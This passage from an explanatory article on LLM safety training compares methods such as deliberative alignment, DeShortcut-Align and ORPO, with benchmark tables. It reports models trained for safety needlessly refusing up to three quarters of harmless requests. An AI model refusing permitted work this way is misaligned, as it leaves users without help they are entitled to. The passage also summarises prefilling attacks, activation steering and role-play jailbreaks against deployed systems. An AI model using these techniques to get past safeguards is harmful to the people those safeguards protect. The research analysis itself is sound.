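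| Format only | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Format and training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Format only | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Format and training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

Training produced most of Llama's improvement, while the format alone produced more than half of Qwen's. Average scores on six general tests hardly changed. Human testers still got unsafe answers from the trained Llama model 41.5% of the time, so despite an average above 90%, it has a serious weakness against people who adapt to it.

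The training also increased over-refusal. On XSB, another set of harmless but risky-sounding requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen. Half the training conversations were harmless, but they came from a collection of general dialogues, which may have included few borderline requests. An explicit decision gives training a clear target, but the model still needs borderline examples to learn which requests to refuse.

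OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced in December 2024, gives the model written rules to apply. A reasoning model first receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, and writes out how the policy applies before it answers. A judge model that also has the policy selects the good examples. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on them with the policy removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall the rules. The idea is the same as in Meta's context distillation, except that the training text includes the reasoning. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a judge that has the policy scores the answers without seeing the reasoning, to avoid rewarding reasoning that only looks good.

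A model trained to reason about safety rules could apply a rule to a kind of request that its safety examples never covered, because the rule doesn't depend on the request's wording. Later results are mixed. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained this way, the decision whether to refuse formed gradually on contested requests, but across all prompts it was usually fixed within the first fifth of the reasoning.

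Reasoning also seems to give little protection once an answer is under way. Zhang and colleagues report that beginning a model's answer with 25 harmful tokens cut refusals of AdvBench requests from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. This is probably because a model reasons before it answers, so it has no chance to reason if the answer has already been started. A model could be good at applying a policy and still not have learned to stop when its own text breaks that policy.

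### Shortcuts that survive in reasoning models

A reasoning model can also learn to refuse for the wrong reasons. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, examined a lexical shortcut, which links refusal to alarming words, as in ordinary chat models, and a formatting shortcut, which links refusal to the chat template, the fixed text and markers around a user's message. Safety training nearly always includes the template, so a model can learn to rely on it.

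Researchers followed a model through reinforcement learning for safety. During the first 40 steps, rewards rose quickly and refusals came to depend heavily on the template. Over the next 60 steps, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which suggests that the model was relying more on alarming words as a cue to refuse. After about 100 steps, nearly every answer earned full reward, so training had almost nothing left to correct.

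DeShortcut-Align handles each shortcut separately. To find the words that trigger refusals, Liu and colleagues hide one token of a harmful request at a time and measure how much the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens changes. If hiding "exploit" lowers the average from −0.2 to −1.0, the word scores 0.8. A language model then writes harmless requests that contain the highest-scoring words, and the reasoning model trains on helpful answers to them.

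For the formatting shortcut, the researchers run each example twice, once normally and once with the model unable to attend to the template. The supervised loss is

$$-\ln \pi_\theta(y \mid X) - \alpha \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid X_{\text{cf}})$$

where $X$ is the whole input, $X_{\text{cf}}$ is the input with the template hidden, and $y$ is the safe answer. A model that recognises harm only with the template's help does badly on the second term. The reinforcement learning version applies the same idea to answers that a judge has rated safe.

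These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The middle column shows how many percentage points its safety rate lost, on average, when the researchers removed the template:

| Training | Harmful requests handled safely | Loss without the template | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% |
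| With harmless requests added | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% |
| With the template check added | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% |
| Both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% |

The second row shows that a high safety score can hide over-refusal. The model looks almost perfectly safe, but it refuses about three quarters of the harmless requests. More surprisingly, the third row shows that the model's dependence on the template doubled when the harmless requests made alarming words a poor guide. Blocking one shortcut can therefore strengthen another, and a developer who measured only over-refusal would count this as a clear success.

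With both changes, the average score on mathematics, programming and general knowledge was 65.8, compared with 63.9 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 67.7 before any safety training. The supervised version reduced safety more. On one set of jailbreak prompts, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's safety rate from 84.8% to 76.0%, and Qwen3-4B's from 94.0% to 80.4%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that their method makes models judge the user's intent. The model in the table still refused 47% of harmless requests on the hardest of the three over-refusal tests, so it evidently relies on surface features some of the time.

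### How different training changes the mechanism of refusal

Most of these studies judge a method by the model's answers. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) also examined what different methods produce inside the model. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways: ordinary SFT, odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), and reasoning-augmented SFT, which uses examples that explain why the request is safe or harmful before giving the answer.

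ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, it lowers

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(y_w) - \lambda \ln \sigma\left(\ln \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the answer, and $\lambda$ weights the comparison. If $P$ is 0.5 for the refusal and 0.2 for the harmful answer, the odds are 1 and 0.25. Their ratio is 4, and the comparison part of the loss is $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$ before weighting. Lowering the harmful answer's $P$ to 0.1 raises the ratio to 9 and roughly halves this part of the loss, to about 0.11. Unlike DPO, ORPO has no reference model, so nothing in the loss explicitly keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself.

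The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a test that includes several kinds of jailbreak, and how often it refused harmless *XSTest* questions:

| Training | Harmful answers: Llama | Gemma | Qwen | Needless refusals: Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
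| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

Training with explanations improved on plain SFT in both respects for every model. Gemma became much safer while refusing almost no harmless questions. But on 2,000 harder jailbreak prompts, the models trained with explanations still gave harmful answers 37% to 45% of the time, compared with 3% to 22% for the ORPO models. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the two SFT methods used 20,000 prompts and ORPO used 11,179.

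Nguyen and colleagues swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal, to locate refusal inside each model. The refusal directions of the SFT and ORPO models were more similar to each other than to that of the model trained with explanations. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after SFT or ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with explanations.

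The components that most affected refusal also varied. In Llama trained with SFT, a single attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training with explanations, the largest effect came from one of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately. In Gemma trained with SFT or ORPO, many components contributed about equally.

The researchers then tried to correct the models by strengthening or weakening the refusal direction as they ran. In Gemma trained with explanations, strengthening it cut harmful answers by 18.8 percentage points without much effect on general knowledge. Weakening it in the ORPO version reduced needless refusals from about 31% to 20%. Adjusting one attention head in Gemma didn't work well, probably because the other heads compensated. In Llama, even moderate strengthening damaged general knowledge. It lowered the SFT version's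 score on 200 exam questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and a stronger setting reduced the score to zero.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a trilemma, in which none of the methods met all three of their goals. They wanted refusal not to depend on a few components, safety improvements not to damage the model's other abilities, and small local changes to be enough to correct its mistakes. Gemma trained with ORPO came close to meeting the first goal, but it refused too much, and changing a single attention head could not correct this. The reasoning-augmented version was easier to correct, but writing out the reasoning makes every answer take more computation.

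A plausible reason for part of this conflict is that a small change can't do much to a mechanism spread over many parts. But the experiments cover only three methods and three models of similar size, and leave out reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers during training. These methods fell short, but that doesn't prove every method must. The measurements were also somewhat unstable. When the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice with the same settings, it changed from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

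### A safer model and a safer deployed system

A company that runs a chat service may put one classifier before the model to screen requests and another after it to screen answers, and may also monitor both for repeated misuse. Meta, Google, IBM and NVIDIA have released classifiers that other developers can run alongside their own models.

Such a classifier can make a system much safer without changing the model. After 500 tokens of a harmful answer to an AdvBench request, Gemma 2 9B on its own refused 0.4% of the time. In the same test, Zhang and colleagues found that Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged 94.6% of the conversations and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 flagged 99.6%. A system using either classifier would be fairly safe in this situation, even though the model itself could almost never recover.

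Classifiers also make mistakes. Llama Guard wrongly flagged only 1.3% of answers to *XSTest* questions, but 13.2% of answers to a general-knowledge exam and 6.7% of answers to programming tasks. A test that uses alarming words would have missed most of these errors. A classifier that reads only finished answers may also act too late if the service shows text as the model writes it.

How much a classifier adds depends on whether it fails on the same requests as the model. Suppose a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 5% of harmful answers. If these failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of harmful requests get through. If the same disguises work on both, the figure could be as high as 5%. Qi and colleagues note that people have jailbroken monitoring models as well.

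A refusal rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the developer tested. A company's system card reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. A low rate of harmful answers in one could come from the model's training, the classifiers around it, or both. The difference matters most when the model leaves the company's control. The effects of recovery training stay in downloaded weights until someone fine-tunes them away, while classifiers, repeated checks and constrained fine-tuning protect only the services that use them. ShallowDefend falls between the two because it combines a trained model with a system prompt that asks for the written decision.

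The distinction also affects public advice. Cybersecurity agencies in Germany, the United States and allied countries have recommended post-training methods such as RLHF to counter attacks on language models, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who warn against treating alignment as something a model either has or lacks. They point to two incidents, one in 2025 and one in early 2026, in which attackers used role play or persistent rewording to get past the safeguards of systems such as Claude Code and GPT-4.1.
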